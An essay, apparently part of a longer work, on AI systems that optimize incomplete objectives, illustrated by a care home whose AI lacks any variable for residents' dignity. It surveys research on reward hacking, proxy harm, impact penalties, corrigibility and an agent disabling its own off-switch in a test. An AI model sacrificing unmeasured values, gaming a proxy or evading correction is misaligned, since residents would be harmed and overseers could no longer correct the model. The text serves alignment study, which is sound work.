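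A compact set includes its boundary and doesn't extend forever in any direction. If we move far enough from any state, we therefore reach states that are infeasible or worth less than u. The set is defined without the floors, which matter only for the second premise, that some unmentioned attribute can fall low enough.

The proof that compactness leads to harm extends the argument for Theorem 1. Compactness guarantees that one of the feasible states with utility at least u has the highest score on the AI's objective. The AI can improve on that score by lowering an unmentioned attribute and raising a mentioned one, if the floor allows it. The new state scores higher than every feasible state with utility at least u, so its own utility must be less than u.

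Without compactness, the trade may keep benefiting the person indefinitely. In an example from Neth, x + y can be at most 5, the person's utility is x + 2y, and the AI's objective is y. Each time the AI lowers x by one unit, it can raise y by one unit, which increases the person's utility by 1 no matter how low x already is.

The recommender shows why the second premise is also necessary. With floors at zero, optimizing revenue and engagement leaves a total of 14.1 out of a possible 20, so the designers lose 5.9 points and can't lose more. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say the example meets the conditions of Theorem 2, but the theorem's unlimited harm can't happen here. Lowering the floors wouldn't change this. The square of a negative number is positive, so pushing well-being below zero would use up resources instead of freeing them, and the system would still stop at zero.

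Another of Neth's examples has a constraint that works below zero. The world contains happiness x and beauty y, utility is x + y, and 2ˣ + 2ʸ can be at most 20. The best state has both at about 3.32, for a total of 6.64. An AI that maximizes happiness alone pushes beauty to its floor:

- If the floor is 0, happiness reaches 4.25 and the total is 4.25.
- If the floor is −5, happiness reaches 4.32 and the total is about −0.7.
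- If the floor is −100, happiness is still about 4.32 and the total is about −95.7.

Lowering the floor from 0 to −100 gains less than a tenth of a point of happiness and costs 100 points of beauty.

### How low can dignity go?

In the care home, dignity is a yes-or-no variable worth 10 points or nothing. An AI that ignores it can therefore lower the person's score through dignity by at most 10 points per resident, so Theorem 2's unlimited harm can't occur.

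But this floor may come from how the person defined the variable. D=0 covers both a resident whose carers forget to knock and one whose carers humiliate them all day. The person could treat these alike because the second was rare in the homes they knew. If they would value constant humiliation at −50 points, an AI could do more harm, by the person's own values, than the human model shows.

Neth criticizes compactness because it excludes every utility function that has a lowest value, yet optimizing a proxy can clearly do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. Neth instead proposes a condition called Actual Balance, which holds when some attribute missing from the proxy is now above its minimum and every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the present one. Together with Theorem 1, this condition implies that the AI will eventually leave the person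 worse off than at the start.

Without dignity, even perfect health for everyone would be worth only 10 points. A care home that starts with ordinary human care, worth 13.6 points, therefore satisfies Actual Balance. A home that starts with machine care, worth 9.9 points, satisfies it only if health without dignity falls slightly short of perfect. If restrained care, worth 7 points, is the best available without dignity, both homes satisfy the condition.

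Actual Balance seems more useful than compactness for deciding whether to deploy an AI, because it compares the outcome with what the person already has. It doesn't indicate how soon the harm would come, and neither do the two theorems, which describe only where optimization ends.

### Do unmapped variables compete with mapped ones?

Theorem 1 assumes that every attribute uses resources that the AI could spend on something else. This is plausible for some parts of dignity, such as unhurried conversation, which takes staff time. Other parts, such as knocking before entering, use almost no resources, so an AI that maximizes health would have little reason to stop them, but also no reason to protect them.

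Economists have studied the same problem in employees. Holmstrom and Milgrom, in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), showed that workers shift effort from tasks that are hard to measure to ones that are easy to measure. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) explains that two tasks are substitutes if effort on one makes further effort on the other harder, and complements if it makes further effort on the other easier. Theorem 1 describes attributes that compete as substitutes do.

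In the human model, though, dignity improves health. Suppose a home with machine care can spend money either on training that lets another 10% of residents keep their dignity or on better medicine. The training would also raise the share of residents in good health by 3 percentage points. An AI that maximizes health will choose the training unless the medicine would raise that share by more than 3 points. The person also values dignity itself, so they would choose the training unless the medicine would raise the share by more than 13 points. If the medicine would raise it by 8 points, the AI will wrongly choose the medicine.

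Theorem 1 fails in such a case because reducing dignity does not always make more health possible. The AI stops reducing dignity when a further reduction would lower health as much as it raises it. But the AI then preserves dignity only as a means to health, and will stop preserving it if it finds a means that works better, such as restraint.

Some ways of improving health might also improve dignity, because healthier residents need less help with washing and dressing. This protects dignity only if the AI chooses one of those ways. Neth points out that correlations like this one often break down under optimization, and that Theorem 1 helps explain why.

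*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion in a model where the AI partly shares its designers' goals. Suppose two aspects of quality are equally valuable and each equals the square root of the effort spent on it, but the designers evaluate only one. If evaluation and the designers' real goals influence the AI equally, the unevaluated aspect gets 20% of the effort instead of 50%. Wang and Huang argue that unevaluated aspects can "free-ride" on effort spent on related ones, which reduces the distortion without removing it. However, an AI may find it harder to share a concern for dignity if nothing definite in its model corresponds to dignity.

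The theorems also assume that every attribute has a definite level in every state. This holds if dignity has a counterpart that the search missed. If dignity has rival counterparts, such as personal attention and residents' control over their own day, we can apply Theorem 1 to each. The AI would tend to minimize personal attention because it takes staff time, but residents' control over their day might require little staff time and survive.

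An AI model with a variable that only partly matches the human concept of dignity may still be able to detect the worst outcomes. It might not be able to identify which well-treated residents keep their dignity, but the worst outcomes are among the clear losses of dignity, which it can represent. If the concept refers to nothing real, the AI can't lower anyone's dignity, but it may still destroy the real things that the person had in mind.

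### Objectives that mention everything

An objective can be imperfect without leaving out any variables. Neth gives the example of someone whose utility is αx + βy but who uses x + y because they don't know the weights α and β.

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, study tradeoff proxies, which rise with every attribute the person values but may trade one off against another at the wrong rate. A state is efficient if no attribute can rise without another falling. Cross and colleagues prove that, when the feasible states are bounded, some tradeoff proxy brings utility down to a given level η or lower, however the AI optimizes it, if and only if some efficient state has utility η or less.

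The simple half of the proof shows that an objective that rises with every attribute is always highest at an efficient state, since otherwise the AI could still raise it. The harder half shows that for any efficient state, however bad for the person, we can construct a tradeoff proxy that is highest there and nowhere else.

One example is an AI that runs a restaurant and whose objective depends on both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. The state in which it serves as many meals as possible, with no regard for satisfaction, is efficient. Some objective that increases with satisfaction therefore still leads the AI to sacrifice satisfaction completely.

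In the recommender, suppose the objective includes all four attributes but gives revenue ten times the weight of each of the others. Revenue then ends at 9.9 and the others at about 1 each, for a total of 12.8. This is worse than the 14.1 that the designers got by leaving out diversity and well-being.

Finding a counterpart for dignity is therefore not enough to make an AI safe to follow. The person must also know how much dignity is worth compared with health, including in situations they have never considered. For the three kinds of care, a rough answer would be enough. If the AI valued dignity at 3 points instead of 10, it would still choose ordinary human care. At 2 points it would choose machine care, and below a third of a point it would choose restraint. An AI comparing thousands of schedules would have more close choices, so smaller errors could change its decision.

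Still, giving an attribute some weight can be much better than giving it none. In the example of happiness and beauty, with a floor of −100, leaving out beauty gave a total of −95.7. If the AI instead weighed happiness a thousand times as heavily as beauty, the total would be about −1.3. As beauty falls, each cut frees fewer resources, so even a tiny weight eventually stops the AI from cutting beauty further.

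This protection holds only for some problems. Suppose 10 units of money can be split between health and dignity, and the person's utility is the sum of the square roots of the two amounts, so they prefer an even split. Maximizing the plain sum of the amounts, with 1% extra weight on health, would put all the money into health. The weights are almost right, but the objective doesn't reflect that the person values each additional unit less.

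### How likely is a bad objective?

Cross and colleagues prove that bad objectives exist, not that an AI is likely to have one. Another of their theorems covers a test that requires an AI's values to match a person's almost exactly in almost all situations. However strict the test, some objective passes it and still leads to the person's worst outcome. We can construct one by adding a very narrow spike to the person's own values at the state they like least. Testers almost never sample that state, but a powerful enough optimizer will find it.

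Cross and colleagues accept that such an objective is "not particularly natural". To say how likely a bad objective is, we would need a probability distribution over the objectives that training produces. They suggest one that favours simple objectives, but note that an objective's simplicity depends on the language used to describe it.

Leaving out dignity is the default mistake with a partial map and doesn't require a contrived setup. The more important uncertainty is therefore whether the resulting objective leads to serious harm.

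*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) treats both the designers' true preferences and the AI's objective as random, and measures how much information the objective contains about the preferences. Under the paper's conditions, virtually any fixed objective about outcomes leads a sufficiently capable AI to catastrophe, unless the designers supply an impractically large amount of information about their preferences. Less capable AIs are safer, and limiting capability by the right amount produces valuable results.

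The assumption is that, in the relevant settings, pursuing an arbitrary objective almost always ends much worse than the present. This is not true of an AI that can only choose among our three kinds of care. Picking one at random would be worth about 10.2 points on average, slightly more than machine care. The assumption is more plausible for an AI that can rearrange most of the world.

Rohin Shah, who writes the Alignment Newsletter, calls Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model a nice formalization of several important ideas, but he doubts that utility maximization is a good model of how AI systems will behave by default. An AI that stops early, or that people keep correcting, might never reach the states that these theorems describe.

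The harm from a given amount of optimization also depends on how the objective's errors are distributed. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes results for selecting the options with the highest scores. If extremely good options are more common than extremely large errors, selecting more strictly continues to help. As large errors become more common, selection first becomes useless and then harmful.

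Restrained care has a projected utility of 15.18 points, but its real value to the person is 7. We don't know how many other schedules have errors this large. Counting them would require judging dignity under schedules that nobody has tried, and the AI model has no definite variable for dignity.

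## Ways to act on values whose variables have no counterpart

Someone has to choose a form of care for the home even if dignity (D) has no counterpart in the AI model. We can judge a rule for choosing by how it handles the three options so far: ordinary human care, which the person values at 13.6 points, machine care (9.9), and restrained care (7).

### Assuming the worst about dignity

A cautious manager might refuse to guess how many residents keep their dignity and compare the options by their worst cases. If the share could be anything from nobody to everybody, these are the possible values:

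| Option | Worst case | Best case |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary human care | 5.6 | 15.6 |
| Machine care | 6.9 | 16.9 |
| Restrained human care | 7 | 17 |

Restrained care has the highest worst case, so the manager would choose the option that the person likes least. This happens because the person's utility is additive, U(x, y) = f(x) + g(y), so the worst case for an option is its value of f plus the lowest possible value of g. That lowest value is the same for every option, so the ranking depends only on f, which here is health, and unlimited caution about dignity leads to the same choice as ignoring it.

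Restrained care also minimizes the largest possible regret, which is the most an option could fall short of the best alternative. The largest possible regret is 9.9 points for restrained care, 10.1 for machine care and 11.4 for ordinary human care.

The natural reply is to narrow the range. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, do this by treating the objective that designers write down as evidence of what they want. In their example, Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She doesn't mention lava, because there is none where she tests the robot. The method assumes that designers tend to write objectives that work well in the settings they have in mind:

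P(written objective | true objective) ∝ exp(β × true value of the resulting behaviour in those settings)

Here β measures how reliable the designers are. A penalty for lava would have made no difference on Alice's test ground, so leaving it out is no evidence that she doesn't mind lava. The robot therefore treats many penalties as possible, plans for a severe one, and avoids the lava.

In the care home, this suggests a narrow range for familiar kinds of care and a wide one for unfamiliar kinds. If we accept the person's estimates of 80% and 30% for the two ordinary kinds and allow any share under restraint, the worst cases are 13.6, 9.9 and 7, so the manager would now choose ordinary human care. But the manager would also reject a new nursing schedule that kept 80% of residents healthy, because its worst case is only 8, even though the schedule would be worth 17.5 if 95% of residents kept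 their dignity under it.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, point out that inverse reward design assumes the written objective was right for the original settings. A person who writes "maximize health" while thinking of the two ordinary kinds of care has already made a mistake, because that objective favours machines. The method would treat this mistake as evidence that the person prefers machines.

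Another option is to measure the worst case against a baseline, one of several variants that *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes. Suppose the baseline is the ordinary human care the home uses now. Keeping it changes nothing, whatever dignity turns out to be. Machine care adds 1.3 points of health but could reduce dignity by up to 10 points, so its worst case is a loss of 8.7. The worst case for restrained care is a loss of 8.6. The manager would therefore keep the human carers.

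However, a manager who followed this rule in a home that already restrained its residents would keep restraining them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove an extreme version of this result in their model. If an AI might reduce an unmentioned attribute by any amount for a tiny gain elsewhere, switching the AI off immediately gives the best worst-case outcome.

### Acting only where the candidate counterparts agree

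If dignity has several candidate counterparts, we can rule out any option that does worse than some alternative on all of them. Suppose one reading of "dignity" is being treated with respect, which fits the person's original figures. Another is privacy, which machines protect better because no other person sees residents being washed:

| Option | Keep dignity (respect) | Keep dignity (privacy) | Utility (respect) | Utility (privacy) |
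|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary human care | 80% | 80% | 13.6 | 13.6 |
| Machine care | 30% | 90% | 9.9 | 15.9 |
| Restrained human care | 0% | 20% | 7 | 9 |

Restrained care is worse than the other two options on both readings, so we can reject it without deciding what dignity means. Those two remain unranked, because human carers are better on the first reading and machines are better on the second.

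Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a robot has two sensors that always agreed in training. In a new setting, one sensor reads some squares as grass and the other reads them as the target. A robot that literally follows the written objective goes to those squares, but one that uses inverse reward design goes to a target on which both sensors agree.

The weakness of this rule is that its results depend on which candidates we admit. If we also counted safety from falls as a reading of "dignity", everyone under restraint would have dignity on that reading, restrained care would be worth 17 points, and we could no longer reject restrained care. If we admitted every possible function, we would be back to the ranges of the worst-case rule, which overlap so much that we could not rule anything out.

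We can limit the list to readings that satisfy the statements the person treats as essential. For example, one such statement might be that most people lose their dignity when somebody straps them to a chair. This rules out reading dignity as safety from falls, but still allows respect and privacy. The list may still be too short, though. An AI that searches thousands of schedules could find one that scores well on respect and privacy but violates some aspect of dignity that nobody listed.

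The rule also doesn't settle the choice between human carers and machines. Averaging would rank machines higher if privacy had a weight above about 0.62, but choosing that weight is a value judgement, so it seems right for the AI to leave it to the person.

### Leaving the unmapped part of the world alone

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider an AI that keeps every attribute left out of its objective at its starting level. In their Proposition 2, the objective is the person's utility function with those starting levels filled in. The objective then equals the person's actual utility in every state the AI can reach, so any increase in the objective also increases the person's utility.

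In the recommender example, holding diversity and well-being at their starting levels would stop the system at a total utility of 19.5. The best possible total is 20, and without this constraint the system would end at 14.1.

If the care home's AI could hold dignity at 80%, it could not introduce machines or restraint, but it could still give residents a vaccine that improved their health without affecting their dignity. But the AI can't hold dignity fixed if it can't locate it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that it is fundamentally difficult to avoid affecting a large and unknown set of attributes.

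Impact measures try to get round this by penalizing changes to the world in general. Krakovna and colleagues subtract a penalty from the AI's reward in proportion to how far the world has moved from a baseline. They show that the choice of baseline matters:

- Starting state: in a simulated sushi restaurant, the AI takes a dish off the conveyor belt so that a hungry customer can't eat it, because eating it would change the world irreversibly.
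- What would have happened if the AI had never acted: an AI with the task of saving a vase from the end of a conveyor belt collects its reward and then puts the vase back, because the vase would otherwise have broken.
- What would have happened if the AI had done nothing at the latest step: the AI avoids both mistakes, provided that the penalty also covers delayed effects.

We also need a measure of distance from the baseline. If we ask only whether the AI can return to the baseline, breaking one vase counts the same as breaking a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues instead propose relative reachability, the average loss in the AI's ability to reach every possible state:

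d = average over all states s of max(R(baseline, s) − R(current, s), 0)

R measures how easily the AI can reach s from a given starting point. Pushing a box into a corner makes many states unreachable, so it carries a larger penalty than pushing the box somewhere it can be moved back from.

Attainable utility preservation, which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced, uses goals instead of states. The designers give the AI a set of extra goals and penalize each action a by

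Σ |Qᵢ(a) − Qᵢ(do nothing)|,

where Qᵢ is the best score that the AI could expect on goal i afterwards. The extra goals can be random. Spilling paint in a factory interferes with every goal that needs a clean floor, and one of those may be the goal that the designers forgot. The penalty also covers increases in ability, because an AI that gained power could resist correction.

In small simulated worlds, five random goals were enough to prevent side effects such as wedging a crate in a corner. But the simplest version failed a test in which the AI could disable its own off-switch, because the penalty covered only the immediate effect of each action. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) found that a single random goal prevented many side effects in SafeLife, a much larger simulated world. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi,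 2025) extends the method to an AI that can't observe the full state of the world, by measuring changes in what the AI expects given its beliefs.

These measures can miss the harm of restraining a person in care. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) observes that they protect the AI's own options. An AI that straps a resident into a chair can undo the straps a minute later, so it loses almost none of its options and the penalty is small, even though the resident may spend years in the chair. The paper instead gives a limit on harm to the person receiving care priority over every other objective, but to apply that limit to dignity we would need to define loss of dignity.

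Measuring an AI's side effects against a baseline of doing nothing can also leave harm unpenalized. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an AI driving on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. The AI then gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. If an AI running a care home did nothing, residents would go without food, so restraining them might look harmless by comparison.

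We may be able to hold dignity fixed without locating it exactly, if we know a larger set of variables that contains everything it depends on. For example, we could let the AI change residents' diets and vaccines but not how anyone speaks to them, washes them or moves them. Dignity would then stay at 80% under any reading that depends only on such treatment. But the AI also couldn't improve how staff treat residents. We would also have to choose the set carefully, because if we let the AI change all medicines, it could sedate people.

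### Asking people and updating the objective

A manager who visits the home can see that residents in straps have lost their dignity, even if the AI has no variable for dignity. Repeated human judgement can therefore partly substitute for the missing variable.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell study this approach in their model by letting a person change the objective at regular intervals. They define the sensitivity of an attribute as how much utility an increase in it adds per unit of resources:

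sensitivity of attribute i = (∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ)

Their Theorem 3 applies to an objective whose variables are the J most sensitive attributes, with the others entered as constants at their current levels. If the AI wastes no resources and the world stays close enough to its current state, any increase in this objective also increases the person's utility.

In the recommender, the sensitivity of an attribute at level s is 1/(2s), so the attributes at the lowest levels are the most sensitive. Revenue and engagement start at 3, with a sensitivity of 1/6, while diversity and well-being start at 6, with a sensitivity of 1/12. The designers' original objective is therefore right at first, but it stops being right when all four attributes reach 5, and the designers should then stop the system.

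The guarantee requires the AI to move slowly. If its speed is below ε and people review it after every interval δ, it moves less than εδ between reviews. Proposition 4 guarantees improvement if the whole region within that distance is close enough for Theorem 3 to apply. A faster recommender could overshoot the best point before its designers react.

Even a slow AI may stop short of the best outcome. Suppose revenue, engagement and diversity are each at 3 and well-being is at 8.5, for a total of 17.5. An objective that includes only two attributes can't cover all three of the most sensitive ones, so Theorem 3's guarantee doesn't apply. Proposition 5 avoids this problem by combining review with low impact. In each round, the objective includes only the most and least sensitive attributes, and the AI holds the others fixed. The process then converges to the best possible state, but it needs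 the assumptions of both methods.

These results concern small, continuous changes, and switching a whole home to restraint is a large jump. Trying each new schedule on a few residents first would make the change more gradual. If the AI tried restraint on one ward in twenty, residents there would lose 6.6 points each, or 0.33 averaged over the home. A manager who visited the ward could then stop the trial out of ordinary human care. A manager who read only the AI's reports would see the share in good health rise from 56% to 70% and might extend the trial.

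Nayebi proposes an AI with five objectives in strict order: deferring to people, keeping its off-switch working, telling the truth, having a low impact and doing its task. This ordering keeps the AI open to correction, but that alone doesn't guarantee that people benefit. To guarantee benefit, Nayebi assumes, among other things, that people always switch the AI off when they should expect its action to be worse than stopping. People can't do this for losses of dignity they don't notice.

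An AI also has to know when to ask. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) trained small AI agents on examples of mistakes and tested them on new tasks where the right contact was unclear. None of the trained versions learned to ask. The paper describes earlier work that taught agents to ask by training them on clarifying conversations.

Useful feedback can be more specific than a penalty. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studied language-model agents that did favours for one another, some of which could harm an absent team. A penalty for harmful favours reduced the rate of harm among risky favours from 43.9% to 24.1%, but it also reduced the share of all favours granted from 77.5% to 70.5%. Automatic reports of errors caused by an agent's earlier changes seemed to help agents keep granting favours in safer ways. Such reports need a test that detects the harm, and a person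 would have to judge harm to dignity.

Despite these problems, Marklund and colleagues consider having an AI keep learning human preferences a promising alternative to limiting its capabilities. Their result that fixed objectives lead to catastrophe assumes that designers specify the objective once, before the AI learns about its environment. Designers could instead keep the AI close to familiar behaviour or stop its learning early, but both methods also limit how much good it can do.

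### Rebuilding the value in the new model

We could also translate the person's utility into the AI model's terms. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) considers an AI that adopts a better model after its goal was defined in terms of the old model's states. The goal may have no clear meaning in the new model, which de Blanc calls an ontological crisis.

De Blanc's solution is a map φ that assigns each new state a probability distribution over old states. The utility of a new state is then the average utility of the old states it might correspond to. A second map goes from the old states to the new ones, and de Blanc writes it as φ⁻¹ although it need not be an exact inverse.

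The maps should let each model simulate the other. To predict the result of an action in the new model, we can translate the current state into the old model, apply the action there and translate back. Let T₀ and T₁ describe how actions change the state in the old and new models, and let E₀ and E₁ describe what the AI would sense in each state. De Blanc chooses the maps that minimize

Σ KL(T₁ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀φ) + KL(E₁ ‖ E₀φ) + Σ KL(T₀ ‖ φT₁φ⁻¹) + KL(E₀ ‖ E₁φ⁻¹),

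where the sums cover all actions, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly one distribution approximates another.

In de Blanc's example, an AI believes that it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right and can sense only whether it is at an end. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. A computer search from ten random starting points produced this map:

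| New square | Corresponding old square | Utility if the goal is the right-hand end | Utility if the goal is the third old square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The AI should still go to the right-hand end, as expected. The last column uses a different goal to show what the map does in a less clear case. The middle square gets half the value because it fits two old squares about equally well.

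De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc. It works only for models with a finite number of states and takes too much computation for large ones. It also uses only the structure of the two models and ignores what the states mean to the person, which could lead to serious mistakes in the care home.

Suppose we keep the counterparts for who gives care and for health, and choose the share of residents with dignity that makes the human model's health predictions fit best. For ordinary human care and machine care, the fitted shares match the person's own figures of 80% and 30%. For restrained care, 70% of residents are in good health, but the human model predicts at most 60% with human carers, and only when everyone keeps their dignity. The best fit is therefore that all restrained residents keep their dignity, which makes restraint worth 17 points.

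We could fix this case by telling the AI that people in straps don't keep their dignity, but the fix would then come from the person's judgement, not the structure of the models. In other cases, several restatements of a value agree in every familiar situation, and the structure doesn't settle which one to use. Alignment researchers call it model splintering when a concept that was clear in one model splits into several in a more detailed one. For example, respect and privacy favour the same choices when humans provide ordinary care, but different choices when machines do. More detail doesn't always splinter a value. If respect and privacy agreed in every situation, it wouldn't matter which the AI used. An AI that detects a disagreement between plausible restatements has a specific reason to become cautious or ask for help.

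Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* considers what a person should do in this position. It imagines people who value warmth for its own sake and then learn that heat is the disordered motion of particles. They could conclude that warmth was never real and stop valuing it, or value the motion as they had valued warmth. Arbital recommends the second by default, so if X turns out to consist of Y, we should feel about Y as we felt about X. The choice is harder if people had also counted the "heat" of chilli peppers as warmth, because the value could then apply to two different physical things.

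A value can also rest on a mistaken theory. Suppose people had believed that heat was a fluid called caloric and that this fluid made warmth good. According to Arbital, they should go back to the feelings about warmth that they had before the theory and attach those to what really exists, rather than look for whatever real thing most resembles caloric, which might be electricity. Similarly, someone who thought of dignity as an invisible quality that human carers pass on could drop that belief and ask what had mattered to them about how carers treat residents.

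Arbital accepts that logic doesn't force anyone to do this. A person who stopped caring about warmth would be just as consistent as one who came to value moving particles. It is also hard to decide how much of a mistaken theory to discard. Some people came to believe in equal rights because they thought God had created all souls equal, and they might still want equal rights if they stopped believing in God.

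Philosophy has a real example of this kind of rebuilding. Most people assume there is always a definite answer to whether some future person will be them, and they care a great deal about the answer. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit argued that there is no deep fact about this beyond physical and psychological connections, such as memories, intentions and character. Suppose surgeons put each half of your brain into a different body, and both people wake up with your memories and character. They are two different people, so they can't both be you, and there is no reason to say that one is you rather than the other.

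Parfit concluded that identity isn't what matters. He argued that your relation to each of the two people contains what matters in ordinary survival, so you should regard the operation as about as good as surviving. This moved the value from identity to the psychological connections. Because these connections come in degrees, the new value led to some different judgements. For instance, Parfit thought it could be rational to care less about yourself in the distant future if the connections would be weaker. He also thought people could defensibly draw the opposite lesson, that without the deep fact they have no special reason to care about their own futures.

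If careful people can rebuild the same value in different ways, an AI shouldn't rebuild it for them without asking. In the care home, the person could read the AI's description of each schedule and decide which details matter. They would presumably still reject restraint, but might change their mind about machines.

### Matching the rules to the four cases

The best rule depends on why dignity has no definite counterpart:

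| Dignity's position | Most suitable rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Missed counterpart | Ask people | Their answers are examples of the function we are looking for |
| Rival counterparts | Act where the candidates agree | No evidence could show that one candidate is the right one |
| Partial counterpart | Leave it alone | The AI can locate the part that it has to protect |
| Empty concept | Rebuild the value | Nothing fits the old description |

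Even a partial counterpart can help considerably. Suppose the AI can detect clear losses of dignity, which affect 10% of residents under ordinary human care, 40% under machines and everyone under restraint. If the AI must keep clear losses at or below 10%, it can't choose machines or restraint. If it instead assumed the worst, it would still choose restraint, because the residents without a clear loss might also lack dignity.

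If the AI's model has a counterpart that we haven't found yet, it makes sense to assume the worst while we keep searching, but only for unfamiliar schedules. In that case, there is a true share of residents who keep their dignity, and caution protects us because we could misjudge it.

We often won't know which case we are in. A reasonable first step is to ask the person about new schedules. Firm, consistent answers suggest a missed counterpart, and lasting doubt suggests rivals.
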